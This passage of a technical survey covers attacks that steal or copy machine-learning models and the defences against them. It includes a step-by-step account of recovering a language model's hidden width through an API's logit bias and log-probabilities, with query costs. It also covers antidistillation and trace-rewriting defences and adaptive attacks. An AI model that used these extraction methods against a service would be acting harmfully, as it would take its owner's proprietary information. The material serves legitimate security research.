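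This fragility could also hurt the owner. Developers often store weights as 16-bit numbers to save memory. The rounding can change a weight by up to 0.05%, which is thousands of times the tolerance that Szentannai and colleagues measured. A customer who wants to compress the model or adapt it to local data would face the same problem as a thief.

A thief may also be able to undo the transformation by merging neurons. Neurons with proportional incoming weights switch on and off together, so the thief can replace each group with one neuron by adding up their rescaled output weights. The +5 and −5 then cancel out. Szentannai and colleagues argue that separating real neurons from deceptive ones takes exponentially many steps, but merging doesn't require separating them. In their toy example, the four hidden neurons form two pairs whose incoming weights and biases are proportional to within 1%.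 They did not test an attacker who merges neurons.

Above all, MimosaNet deters people from modifying stolen weights but does not stop them from running the model as it is or copying it through queries. Szentannai and colleagues report that it resists distillation, but their test trained new networks to imitate the hidden layers. The best of these reached 71% accuracy with 9 extra neurons and about 10% with 72. The paper gives no figure for the unprotected network, so the effect of the defence is unclear. An attacker who sends queries sees only the final answers, not the hidden layers, and MimosaNet leaves those answers unchanged.

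### Hiding the design

Sometimes a model's architecture is worth keeping secret, because a competitor could train a good design on other data. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, Xu and colleagues train a shallow block of convolutional layers to imitate the part of an image network that extracts features, then use it to build a smaller model with similar performance. The owner distributes only the smaller model, so a thief who opens it doesn't see the original architecture. The smaller model still does the same job, and researchers who later developed a query attack expected this defence to have no effect on it, though they did not test this.

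An attacker who can't open the model file may still infer the architecture from side channels such as timing or memory traffic, since each type and size of layer leaves a characteristic trace. *NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that changes these traces while preserving the model's function. An owner could run one wide layer as two narrow ones and join the results, so that the attacker counts an extra layer. The tool made ResNet-18, a common image network, look like an architecture that differed by 44 layers, and slowed the model by only 2%. In another example, a layer with 64 input and 128 output channels appeared to have 207 and 93, also with a 2% slowdown.

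### Finding the width of a language model

The attacks that exploit bends work on small ReLU networks. For commercial language models, the best evidence comes from the last-layer attack by Carlini and colleagues, which relies on the hidden state having far fewer entries (h) than the vocabulary has tokens.

A model with three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, a and b, shows how this reveals the width. Suppose its last layer returns the logits a, b and a + b. Two prompts might give (1, 2, 3) and (4, 1, 5). A third gives (6, 5, 11), which is twice the first response plus the second. Every other response is also a combination of the first two, so the attacker can infer that the hidden state has two entries. In general, the collected responses form a matrix Q = W·H, where W is the last layer and H holds the hidden states. The rank of Q, the number of independent directions in it, can't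 exceed the hidden width h, and in practice it almost always equals h.

Computers round numbers, so real responses are never exact combinations of one another. The attacker therefore calculates singular values, which measure how strongly the responses vary in each direction, and looks for a sudden drop. With Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden width of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 values. The estimated width was off by at most one for five of the six open models tested. For GPT-2 Small, the attack estimated 757 instead of 768 because the remaining directions were too weak to distinguish from rounding error. Storing the weights of LLaMA-7B at 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 did not change the result.

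No commercial API returned full logit vectors, so the researchers reconstructed them. OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens. It also let customers set a logit bias, a number added to the logits of chosen tokens to make them more or less likely. The attacker adds a large bias B to four tokens, which pushes them into the top five beside an unbiased reference token. Each log-probability y is the token's biased logit minus a constant that is the same for every token in that response. Subtracting cancels the constant:

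zᵢ − z_ref = yᵢ − y_ref − B

Each query thus gives four relative logits. To find the width h, the attacker needs logits for slightly more than h tokens on each of slightly more than h prompts, which takes about a million queries for a width of 2,048.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
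| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. *Logits of API Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) separately estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096.

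The recovered layer is W multiplied by an unknown invertible matrix, because the model would return the same answers if the inverse of that matrix were applied to its hidden states. After correcting for this matrix, the weights extracted from ada and babbage were nearly identical to the real ones. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical use for the layer. The width is more informative because it tends to grow with a model's total size.

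### Widening the last layer after training

Carlini and colleagues suggest a post-hoc change to hide the width. The owner adds extra columns U to the last layer, at right angles to the existing ones, and attaches a vector of random noise n to the hidden state. The logits become

W·h + U·n

The noise adds new directions to the responses, so an attacker who counts them overestimates the model's width. In a demonstration, the researchers made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024.

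The extra directions must be strong enough to look real but weak enough not to affect the text. The researchers show that the singular values look convincing but do not measure the effect on customers. In this example, the last layer also has a third more weights to store and multiply. The change can only make a model look wider than it is, and the attacker still recovers a space that contains the real last layer along with the decoys.

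If the service draws fresh noise for every query, the attacker can also average it away by repeating each prompt, so the gap at 768 should reappear. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues found in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) that independent noise added directly to the logits began to fail at around 40 repetitions.

They propose generating the noise from the hidden state with a secret key. The same prompt then always gets the same noise, and different prompts get noise that looks unrelated. Even so, the type of noise matters:

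- Adding the same noise to every response fails, because it barely changes the rank.
- Multiplying each logit by a random factor between 1 and 11 spoiled the text of Mistral-7B, an open model, but the width was still visible.
- Rearranging the noise to match the order of the logits, so that the likeliest tokens stay the same, also failed. The rearranged noise revealed the width even without the logits, because their order depends on the hidden state.

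Boyle and colleagues settled on stretching the logits with a smooth function that preserves their order, then adding keyed Gaussian noise. They report that this method withstood every attack they tried and kept the quality of the text high. It protects the design but alters the returned scores, which makes them somewhat less useful to customers who use them.

A more radical option is to remove the bottleneck by replacing the last layer with two layers and a nonlinear step between them. The middle layer would have to be wider than the vocabulary, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the final layer alone would need more than ten billion weights.

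### What Google and OpenAI changed

Carlini and colleagues notified the affected providers in December 2023. Google introduced changes after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited customers' ability to use logit bias and receive log-probabilities in the same query, and neither needed to alter its model. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so the attack did not work on its models.

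The restriction makes the attack more expensive but doesn't block it completely. An attacker who sees only the chosen token can raise another token's bias until that token wins, and the bias needed reveals the gap between the two logits. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when log-probabilities were available. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the attack is about ten times cheaper with both logit bias and log-probabilities than with only one of them. Removing logit bias would stop the attack, but customers use that feature to control a model's output, for example to keep the output to a fixed format. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of these uses. According to Boyle and colleagues, the major models no longer offer the specific queries that the 2024 attack used.

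Services that still accept logit bias may reveal slightly more than the 2024 work suggested. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, used rounding errors to recover a constant added to every logit. Researchers had assumed this was impossible because such a constant leaves the probabilities unchanged. The method works because 32-bit floating-point numbers are spaced further apart above each power of two. For example, logits of 30 and 28 give the same probabilities as 29.875 and 27.875. If the attacker chooses biases that raise the first pair to 32, rounding erases a tiny difference between the two scores, and the tie-breaking rule picks the winner. The same biases leave the second pair just below 32, where the difference survives and the other token wins.

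The method finds the exact values of two logits in at most 52 queries, each returning a single token, if the attacker knows their approximate range and the service's calculations are stable. It worked on all 128 test inputs for a small Qwen model on each of three widely used serving programs. In a separate experiment, Chen and Gong recovered the full last layer of a very small model, with 512 tokens and a width of 64, up to the usual unknown transformation. They also propose subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the customer's biases, which leaves the model's ordinary answers unchanged. In their tests, this fix removed every difference they had been able to detect, and the biases still had the same effect on the chosen tokens.

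### Weights on phones and other devices

Someone who owns the device a model runs on can try to steal the model without using an API. Many phones have a secure area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, that other software can't read. Running the whole model there would protect it, but Lin, Fang and Shi cite measurements in *Bident Structure for Neural Network Model Protection* that neural-network operations ran 50 times slower inside such an area than outside. Memory is also limited. One system they describe sets aside 7 MB, enough for fewer than two million 32-bit weights.

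Owners therefore try to keep most of the computation outside. If 10% of it runs inside at a fiftieth of the speed, the whole model takes 5.9 times as long. With 1% inside, it takes about 1.5 times as long, not counting the time to move data in and out.

A model's owner can store scrambled weights in ordinary memory and keep the key in a secure area. Suppose the owner shuffles the rows of a weight matrix and multiplies each by a secret number. The ordinary processor multiplies the scrambled matrix by the input, and the secure area puts the results back in order and divides out the secret numbers. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the ordinary processor does nearly 17 million multiplications and the secure area only 4,096 divisions. But data has to cross between the processor and the secure area at every layer.

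A thief can approximately undo light scrambling of this kind when the owner has built on a public model, as many do. Multiplying a row by a positive number changes its length but not its direction, and further training usually changes the direction only a little. Suppose the public model has the rows (3, 4) and (5, −12), and the thief finds the scrambled row (6.2, 7.9). The cosine of its angle with the first row is 0.9998, and with the second it is −0.49, so the thief concludes that it is a scaled version of the first row. Dividing it by 2.008, the ratio of the two rows' lengths, gives (3.09, 3.93). If the owner's true row was (3.1, 3.95), the error is under 1%.

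The owner could resist this by storing mixtures of many rows instead of single rows, but stronger scrambling slows the model. Completely unmixing 4,096 outputs takes another 17 million multiplications, this time inside the secure area, which is as much work as the owner was trying to avoid.

Another method is to overwrite selected weights with wrong values, so that the stored file performs badly, and to keep the correct values in secure hardware. *NNSplitter* (2023) keeps the wrong values within the normal range of the weights, because a thief would notice unusually large ones. It also does not simply select the weights with the largest gradients, because a thief could calculate the same gradients and find them. Since the remaining weights are correct, a thief with some training data can also try to repair the model by training it further.

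Lin and colleagues split the network into two branches that receive the same input, a structure they call bident. One branch runs in ordinary memory and the other in the secure area, where a final layer merges their results. Data crosses between the two areas far less often than with layer-by-layer scrambling. The owner must choose this structure before training, which took up to 27 passes through the data, compared with 10 for an ordinary network. All the versions they report classified handwritten digits with at least 99% accuracy.

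Lin and colleagues did not measure how well a thief could do with the exposed branch alone, or after training a replacement for the hidden one. They judged speed by the number of layers rather than timing the model on secure hardware. If the two branches are the same size and the secure hardware is 50 times slower, the exposed branch spends nearly all its time waiting for the hidden one.

Secure hardware can still leak information about a model. Oliynyk and colleagues describe an attack by Hua and colleagues that inferred a network's architecture and weights from patterns of memory access, even though the chip's memory was protected. Yoshida and colleagues extracted weights from electromagnetic emissions, even though the stored data was encrypted. Oliynyk and colleagues found few defences designed specifically to protect models from side-channel attacks, and noted that owners mostly rely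 on general security measures.

### Why copies trained on answers are unaffected

These changes protect against different attackers, and the evidence for most of them is thin.

| Change | What it is meant to prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic layers | Calculating the weights of a ReLU network | No test against the attack itself |
| MimosaNet | Altering or retraining stolen weights | The unaltered file still works |
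| Distilled replacement | Learning the original architecture | The substitute does the same job |
| NeurObfuscator | Inferring the architecture from side channels | Weights and answers stay exposed |
| Wider last layer | Finding a language model's width | Averaging removes fresh noise |
| Scrambled weights or a hidden branch | Reading a model from a device | Slower answers, possible leaks |

None of these changes makes a copy trained on the model's answers any worse. If the changed model gives the same answer to every input, the attacker gets the same training set and therefore the same copy, whatever the training method or number of queries. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this about their own design and recommend adding query limits or a monitor.

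Parasitic layers and a wider last layer change the answers slightly, but their designers try to keep the change too small for customers to notice. GRAD² used much larger distortions, chosen to disrupt the copy's training, and still did only moderate damage to CIFAR-10 copies. Small changes that aren't chosen for that purpose should do far less damage.

Hiding the weights of a model on a phone may just lead a thief to copy the model by querying it instead. The phone's owner can query the model as often as the processor allows without paying for each answer, and if the model runs offline, no one monitors the queries.

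## Experiments that alter the text of language models

Most defences for classifiers distort the scores the model returns. If a language model returns only text, its owner has to change the words instead. This is easier with reasoning models, because the owner can change much of the reasoning trace without changing the final answer.

The trace is also the part that attackers most want. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on a larger model's solutions to the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The small model answered 57.7% of test questions correctly after training on full traces, and 5.2% after training on final answers alone.

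An owner can hide a model's reasoning traces or return only summaries, but customers then cannot follow and check the reasoning. The methods below keep a trace visible and try to make it poor training data. Some steer the model's choice of words as it generates the trace, and others edit the finished trace.

### Choosing words that mislead a copy

In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed changing how the model picks each token. The model normally draws a token at random from its probabilities. Antidistillation sampling first shifts these probabilities towards tokens that would make a copy trained on the text worse.

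The owner needs a stand-in model, with weights θ, and a measure of its skill. Savani and colleagues had the protected model solve some questions they had set aside, then measured how badly the stand-in predicted those solutions. This measure, the loss ℓ(θ), is higher when the stand-in is a worse copy.

Suppose the attacker trains on one more token, x. A small training step of size η moves the weights in the direction that makes x more likely:

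θ′ = θ + η ∇log p(x; θ)

The harm done by the token is the resulting rise in the loss:

Δ(x) = ℓ(θ′) − ℓ(θ)

Calculating this directly is impractical. For every word it writes, the service would have to take a separate training step for each of perhaps 100,000 candidate tokens and measure the loss on the whole set of solutions after each one.

For a small step, the harm is proportional to the dot product of two gradients, ∇ℓ(θ) and ∇log p(x; θ). This is the rate at which the loss rises as the weights move in the direction that makes token x more likely. Because the dot product is symmetric, it is also the rate at which the log-probability of token x rises as the weights move along g = ∇ℓ(θ), the direction that raises the loss. The shortcut uses the second calculation, which takes much less computation because g is the same for every token and the owner can compute it once in advance.

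The owner then keeps two versions of the stand-in. One has its weights moved slightly along g, which makes it worse, and the other has them moved slightly the opposite way, which makes it better. The estimated harm is

Δ̂(x) = [log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ − εg)] / 2ε

A token's score is positive if the worse version is more likely than the better version to produce it. Running each version once gives the scores for the whole vocabulary. Savani and colleagues set the step size ε to 0.01, because rounding errors spoil the estimate if the step is much smaller, and the approximation becomes inaccurate if it is much larger.

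Finally, the service draws the next token with probability proportional to

exp(log p(x)/τ + λ Δ̂(x))

where p(x) is now the protected model's own probability, τ is the sampling temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence.

Suppose the worse version gives a token a probability of 0.33 and the better version gives it 0.27. Their logarithms differ by 0.20, and dividing by 2ε = 0.02 gives a score of 10. If λ is 0.05, the token gets a bonus of 0.5 in the exponent. The table shows the effect on a choice between three tokens, at a temperature of 1.

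| Token | Original probability | Bonus | Multiplied by | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.20 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.35 |

The least likely token is now narrowly the most likely. All three were reasonable choices to begin with, so the sentence should still make sense. A token with an original probability of 1 in 10,000 would stay rare with a bonus of 1, but a bonus of 8 would raise its weight about 3,000-fold, to 0.30, which is enough to compete with token A. The rule has no upper limit on the bonus, so a strong setting can introduce nonsense into the text.

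### Accuracy at different strengths

Savani and colleagues protected DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, used Qwen2.5-3B as the stand-in and trained Llama-3.2-3B as the copy. On GSM8K, a setting that lowered the protected model's accuracy from 90% to 89% lowered the copy's from 65% to 56%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the protected model scored 72% and an ordinary copy 52%. When the defence lowered the protected model's score by four points, the copy's score fell as low as 40%. When they instead raised the temperature until the protected model lost the same four points, the copy still scored about 52%, so randomness does not explain the copy's lower score under the defence.

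Dao and colleagues tested the method again to compare it with their own adapter, CALA, using the same protected model, stand-in and copy. The table gives their averages over three runs on GSM8K. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, rated the fluency of the traces from 1 to 100, regardless of whether the mathematics was right.

| Sampling method | Protected model | Copy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
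| Ordinary sampling | 89.4% | 57.5% | 97 |
| Antidistillation, mildest | 89.2% | 60.5% | 96 |
| Antidistillation, second | 84.5% | 56.3% | 88 |
| Antidistillation, third | 79.1% | 50.8% | 65 |
| Antidistillation, strongest | 66.3% | 40.4% | 37 |

These results are much less favourable. The mildest setting gave no protection, and the third lowered the protected model's score by ten points and the copy's by only seven. The small model scored 43.5% before distillation, so only the strongest setting removed the attacker's whole benefit, and that setting lowered the protected model's score by 23 points.

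In Dao and colleagues' replication, the copy lost about one point on MMLU for each point the protected model lost, compared with three in the original experiment. On the harder problems in MATH, the defence barely changed either model's accuracy. Dao and colleagues had a competing method to promote, but they followed the original protocol closely. Differences in the settings, such as a higher sampling temperature, may partly explain why the results differed.

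CALA did somewhat better in the same test. At the first three settings, copies made under CALA were three to four points less accurate than those made under antidistillation sampling, while accuracy for customers was similar. At the strongest setting, CALA's fluency score was still 79, although results varied widely between runs.

Running both versions of the stand-in for every token doubles the computation if the stand-in is about half the size of the protected model. Savani and colleagues suggest that an owner could use a much smaller stand-in.

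### Rewriting a finished trace

An owner can instead have a second model rewrite the trace after the first model finishes. The answer is already known by then, so it is easier to preserve.

Ma and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. In instruction-based rewriting, the owner gives a language model the trace and tells it what to change. The simplest instruction asked for a trace that was unhelpful for distillation but kept the correct final answer. The researchers then searched automatically for a better instruction. Over five rounds, one language model proposed new instructions, a second used each one to rewrite 100 solutions, and three small stand-in models trained on the results. Each instruction's score was the average fall in the stand-ins' accuracy.

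Under the winning instruction, the rewriter must use formal and densely technical vocabulary, "obfuscating its clarity for a non-specialist audience". The instruction doesn't mention distillation or require the rewriter to keep the answer, although in practice the rewriter did keep the answers.

Gradient-based rewriting calculates the changes instead. A language model represents each token as a vector, or embedding. The owner moves the embeddings of a trace in the direction that would most increase the loss on test questions of a stand-in model trained on that trace. The owner takes ten small steps, limiting how far each embedding can move, then replaces each moved embedding with the nearest real token. The final answer is left untouched. The full calculation needs second derivatives, which are slow to compute, so Ma and colleagues also tried a faster version that makes the trace harder for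 the stand-in to predict. On GSM8K, their embedding method changed more than 100 tokens per trace on average, but it harmed copies much less than the instructions did.

The next table shows results for the winning instruction on GSM8K, with Llama-3.2-3B as the copy. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Protected model | Rewriter | Protected model's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
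| 7 | 120 | 88.8% → 91.6% | 57.7% → 8.6% |
| 7 | 20 | 88.8% → 89.3% | 57.7% → 23.6% |
| 7 | 7 | 88.8% → 88.1% | 57.7% → 30.2% |
| 120 | 120 | 93.5% → 93.3% | 54.5% → 19.9% |

In the first row, accuracy for customers rose because the much larger rewriter corrected some of the protected model's mistakes. On MATH, it rose by about 22 points for the same reason. An owner protecting their best model has no stronger one to use as a rewriter, so the last two rows are more relevant. In those rows, accuracy barely fell for customers but fell by 28 to 35 points for the copy. Antidistillation sampling reduced the copy's accuracy far less for a similar loss to customers.

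The copies perform so poorly that an attacker would notice. A score of 8.6% is far below the 43.5% that Dao and colleagues measured for the same small model before distillation. As with the nasty teacher, the attacker could then go back to the original small model, which scores about 14 points lower than a copy made from unaltered traces.

It is unclear why copies learn so poorly from the rewritten traces. Technical vocabulary alone can't explain it, because copies learned almost as well as usual when Ma and colleagues told the protected model to solve the problems in that style from the start. A rewriter has the whole solution before it begins, so it may state results without the steps that led to them.

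The same technique can also add a watermark by planting a secret phrase in some of the traces. The copy later completes this phrase in a recognisable way.

### Changing the order and removing asides

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) presents PART, a method that makes two changes to a reasoning trace and is meant to keep everything a reader would want.

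The first is to delete self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait". These words have a large effect on training because the copy gives them low probabilities. The gradient for each logit is again the predicted probability minus the supplied one. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the copy gives the token in the trace a probability of 0.9, the gradient has a length of √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14. If the copy gives it only 0.1, the length is √(0.9² + 0.9²) = 1.27, nine times as large. Improbable tokens therefore change the copy's weights most. Ding and colleagues found that many of the improbable tokens in reasoning traces were self-talk, and that copies continued to give them low probabilities throughout training.

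PART also moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of its working. A trace that read "180 divided by 60 is 3, so the journey takes three hours" would become "The journey takes three hours, because 180 divided by 60 is 3". People can follow either order, and mathematicians often state a lemma before proving it. But a copy that learns this order has to state each result before writing the steps for finding it, which is much harder for a language model.

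The researchers had GPT-4o write examples of both changes, then trained a rewriter with 1.5 billion parameters on them. They estimate that the rewriter adds about 4% to the computation for a protected model the size of DeepSeek-R1.

The protection was modest in the paper's highlighted result. A copy with 32 billion parameters scored 54.2% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, after learning from the original traces, and 46.9% after learning from the altered ones. That is a difference of about two of the competition's 30 problems. The copy was much larger and more capable than those in the other experiments here.

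*Answer-then-Edit* (2026) describes a related approach that presents a trace in a more complex way to draw copies away from the underlying reasoning. It also reports that stronger protection tends to make the text less natural.

### Alterations that an attacker can spot

An attacker who can recognise altered traces doesn't have to train on them. If 30% of a service's traces contain obvious gibberish and the rest are sound, an attacker can delete the bad ones and collect the same amount of good data with only about 43% more queries. An attacker who knows a defence is in place can also change the queries to avoid it. Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, therefore argue that an owner should limit how detectable the changes are, as well as how much they harm customers.

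They began with a simple case in which the owner adds random noise to the protected model's logits at k positions in a trace. If the noise vector at each position has an average squared length of σ², they prove that the expected KL divergence between the altered and original distributions is at most

kσ²/2

A larger divergence makes altered text easier to tell from unaltered text. With σ² at 0.1, the upper limit on the divergence is 0.5 for ten altered positions and 5 for a hundred. Hartman and colleagues conclude that altering fewer tokens is harder to detect. The theorem does show that a few small changes are hard to detect, but because it gives only an upper limit, it doesn't prove that detection gets easier with more changes.

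Random noise was a poor defence. Strong noise produced words that broke the grammar, and weak noise usually left the chosen token unchanged, so the researchers deleted whole sentences instead.

Earlier research found that a small number of sentences, called thought anchors, have an unusually large influence on a model's final answer. In these sentences, the model often makes a plan or expresses doubt. Identifying them precisely requires a lot of computation, so a method called TraceGuard just deletes up to a set number of sentences that begin with words such as "Wait", "Alright" or "Hmm". It needs no stand-in, and it can't change the answer because it edits a finished trace.

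Hartman and colleagues measured how much the altered traces differed from the originals in length, wording and meaning. They calculated the difference in meaning as the distance between numerical representations of the two texts. They also measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable the text is to another language model. The table gives results on MATH, again with Llama-3.2-3B as the copy.

| Defence | Protected model | Copy | Change in meaning | Perplexity |
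|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 20.9% | – | 3.27 |
| Antidistillation sampling, mildest | 60.0% | 16.2% | 0.51 | 2.97 |
| Antidistillation sampling, strongest | 46.9% | 14.3% | 0.61 | 2.72 |
| TraceGuard, up to 10 sentences | 66.9% | 18.2% | 0.20 | 3.65 |
| TraceGuard, up to 20 sentences | 66.9% | 16.9% | 0.22 | 3.85 |
| TraceGuard, up to 50 sentences | 66.9% | 15.8% | 0.27 | 4.47 |

When TraceGuard deleted more sentences, the copy got worse and the alteration became easier to notice. At its strongest setting, TraceGuard removed about 35% of the text without making customers' answers less accurate, and it harmed the copy slightly more than antidistillation sampling did at its mildest setting. Deleting random sentences harmed the copy much less, which supports TraceGuard's method of choosing which sentences to delete.

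A limit of ten sentences had almost no effect on the copy's MMLU score, but a limit of 50 lowered it from 49.2% to 38.2%.

The evidence that TraceGuard is hard to spot is weaker. Hartman and colleagues had a language model score 32 traces out of ten for coherence and naturalness. The original traces averaged 9.6, those altered by TraceGuard at its mildest setting averaged 7.3, and those altered by antidistillation sampling at its mildest setting averaged 3.1. But an attacker never sees the original traces, whereas the language model saw each altered trace beside its original. The measures of length, wording and meaning also need the original.

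An attacker can calculate perplexity without the original, and TraceGuard raised average perplexity well above normal. Antidistillation sampling lowered the average, but individual traces varied widely, so some would still stand out. The researchers did not test how many altered traces a detector would catch. An attacker might also notice that a reasoning model never writes "Wait". The method has no effect on a model that doesn't use such words.

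### Whether a reader can still check the reasoning

Savani and colleagues let the model write its trace, then add a prompt for the final answer and grade only the text after that prompt. A model can therefore receive a perfect score even if its trace is nonsense.

The paper's examples show how the text deteriorates. At a setting where the protected model was 82% accurate, a trace about a woman saving for a wallet was easy to follow, apart from one wrong number and an unexplained reference to "Stingy Betty". At 71% accuracy, in a trace about a painter's earnings, the model first repeated the word "fiber" and refused to help with sales calculations, then solved the problem correctly. At 28%, most of the trace was gibberish in two languages.

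Dao and colleagues checked by hand whether the reasoning supported the answer. They took 50 traces produced by antidistillation sampling, at a setting where the protected model was about 79% accurate. Of the 40 with correct answers, nine had a wrong step, a gap, or a conclusion that didn't follow. For CALA, six of the 42 traces with correct answers had such faults. They did not check any traces from the undefended model, so the defences may not have caused all of these faults.

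Ma and colleagues had a language model rate 150 traces from 1 to 5 for coherence, naturalness and ease of reading. The original traces averaged 4.0 and those rewritten with the winning instruction averaged 3.8, compared with 2.7 for antidistillation sampling and 2.4 for DOGe. However, the winning instruction asks for text that non-specialists will struggle to follow, and a language model is a poor substitute for a non-specialist. A customer who wants help with school mathematics might find the rewritten trace useless. Ma and colleagues did not test the rewritten traces on people.

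Ding and colleagues asked 31 participants to compare PART's traces with the originals and with summaries. Across 124 comparisons, most judged PART's traces about as informative as the originals, and they clearly preferred them to summaries. An automatic comparison of the wording gave a similar result, matching 91% of the original passages to the altered version and only 18% to a summary. But the participants rated how much information a trace seemed to contain, and the study did not test whether they could use a trace to find a mistake.

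Removing self-talk can make mistakes harder to understand. Suppose a model writes "17 × 6 = 92. Wait, that's wrong. 17 × 6 = 102." If TraceGuard deletes the middle sentence, the reader sees two contradictory results and no explanation. A rewriter could remove the contradiction, but then the reader wouldn't learn that the model had made an error. A rewritten trace lets customers check an argument for the answer, but that argument may differ from the reasoning the model used.

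### Copies unlike the stand-in

Antidistillation sampling and CALA, like MAD and GRAD², protect the owner only if changes calculated on a stand-in model also harm other models. Dao and colleagues tested three copies from different families on GSM8K, with stand-ins from the Qwen family. The table shows each copy's accuracy at the mildest and strongest settings, measured in single runs.

| Copy | Antidistillation sampling | CALA |
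|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% → 38.6% | 55.5% → 34.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.1% → 29.7% | 35.5% → 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.7% → 54.3% | 78.6% → 67.7% |

In tests of antidistillation sampling, the Llama copy lost almost as much accuracy as the Qwen copy, even though only the Qwen copy was the same model as the stand-in. Savani and colleagues also found broadly similar results whether the models came from one family or two. An owner therefore doesn't seem to need a stand-in that closely matches the copy.

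CALA had the least effect on the Qwen copy, even though its stand-in was a smaller Qwen model. At the strongest setting, the protected model's accuracy was 65.1%, lower than the copy's.

Protection was less reliable when copies were tested on a different subject. Dao and colleagues trained copies on traces from MMLU and tested them on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Under antidistillation sampling, the copy scored 23.1% at the mildest setting and 31.2% at the strongest, although stronger settings are meant to lower the copy's score.

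Ma and colleagues chose their rewriting instruction using stand-ins from the Qwen and Gemma families, and it also harmed Llama copies. Two copies each lost about four-fifths of their accuracy on GSM8K, with Qwen2.5-1.5B falling from 74.9% to 13.6% and Llama-3.2-1B from 30.1% to 5.9%. Ma and colleagues suggest that more capable copies suffer more, because the Qwen copy fell by 61 points and the Llama copy by only 24, but the Llama copy had only 30 points to lose. They also found losses in two stronger copies, with four and eight billion parameters.

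PART and TraceGuard don't use a stand-in to calculate their changes, so they can't be fitted too closely to one, but both depend on how the protected model tends to write. The reported tests of PART used only copies from the Qwen2.5 family. One of those copies had 32 billion parameters, but no other copy in these experiments had more than about 14 billion, so there is little evidence on how the defences would affect the much larger models that a commercial competitor might train.

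## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the defence

Most of the results so far come from tests in which the attacker trains on the altered answers without changing them. An attacker who suspects a defence can try other methods, and can return to ordinary training if none of them works. These tests therefore show the most protection a defence could give. *DistillGuard* (2026), which compares defences for language models against unsuspecting attackers only, describes its figures as upper bounds for this reason.

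Defences can perform much worse once attackers adapt to them. TraintoDefend resisted existing attacks until Wu and colleagues designed one to target its mechanism, and nasty teachers lost most of their effect once attackers flattened the false peaks in their outputs. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) point out that defences against deceptive images, and later against prompts that get round a language model's safeguards, also looked strong until attackers took them into account.

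### Learning from labels alone

An attacker who keeps only the top class from each output avoids many of the defence's distortions but loses the information in the scores. *Black-Box Dissector* presents an attack that recovers some of that information. The attacker hides the part of an image that the copy relies on most and queries the protected model again. If the label changes, the new label shows which other class the image resembles.

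The copy also labels each image itself by averaging its predictions over several partly hidden versions of the image. These softer labels stop it from memorising individual false labels, which helps when a defence mixes them with true ones.

The table compares this attack with the Knockoff attack on CIFAR-10. Both used 30,000 queries and only the labels. Higher settings distort more.

| Defence and setting | Protected model | Knockoff copy | Black-Box Dissector copy |
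|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.56% | 74.44% | 80.47% |
| Adaptive Misinformation, 0.7 | 89.10% | 73.61% | 78.25% |
| Adaptive Misinformation, 0.9 | 85.14% | 54.98% | 74.40% |
| MAD, 0.5 | 91.56% | 71.83% | 80.01% |
| MAD, 0.8 | 89.45% | 58.01% | 79.23% |

The strongest setting of Adaptive Misinformation lowered the Knockoff copy's accuracy by 19 points and the other copy's by six. Customers also lost about six points. The other copy lost less than the Knockoff copy largely because of its own labels. Without them, its accuracy at that setting fell to 61.81%. At the stronger MAD setting, customers lost more accuracy than the attacker did.

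CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so labels alone are nearly enough to copy a model trained on it. On the dataset of 200 bird species, the best version of the attack reached 44.43% accuracy without a defence, compared with 77.10% for the model being copied. An attacker copying a model with that many classes has more reason to try to recover the scores.

### Working back to the true scores

If a defence alters each answer by a fixed rule, an attacker who knows the rule can work out which true answers would have produced the one received. In the earlier reverse-sigmoid example, a returned score of 66.7% could come from a true score of either 80% or 98.8%. If both are equally common, the best estimate is their average, 89.4%, which is wrong by 9.4 points in either case. The returned score is wrong by 13.3 or 32.1 points.

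*ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) generalises this into the Bayes attack. The attacker calculates what the defence would return for many possible score vectors, keeps the vectors whose output matches the answer received, and averages them. If the list of possibilities is complete and properly weighted, no other estimate has a lower expected squared error.

A complete list is impossibly long, so the researchers tested a partial one containing only candidates close to the true scores. A real attacker doesn't know which candidates those are. The results therefore show how much information a defence leaves in its answers, but a real attacker might recover less.

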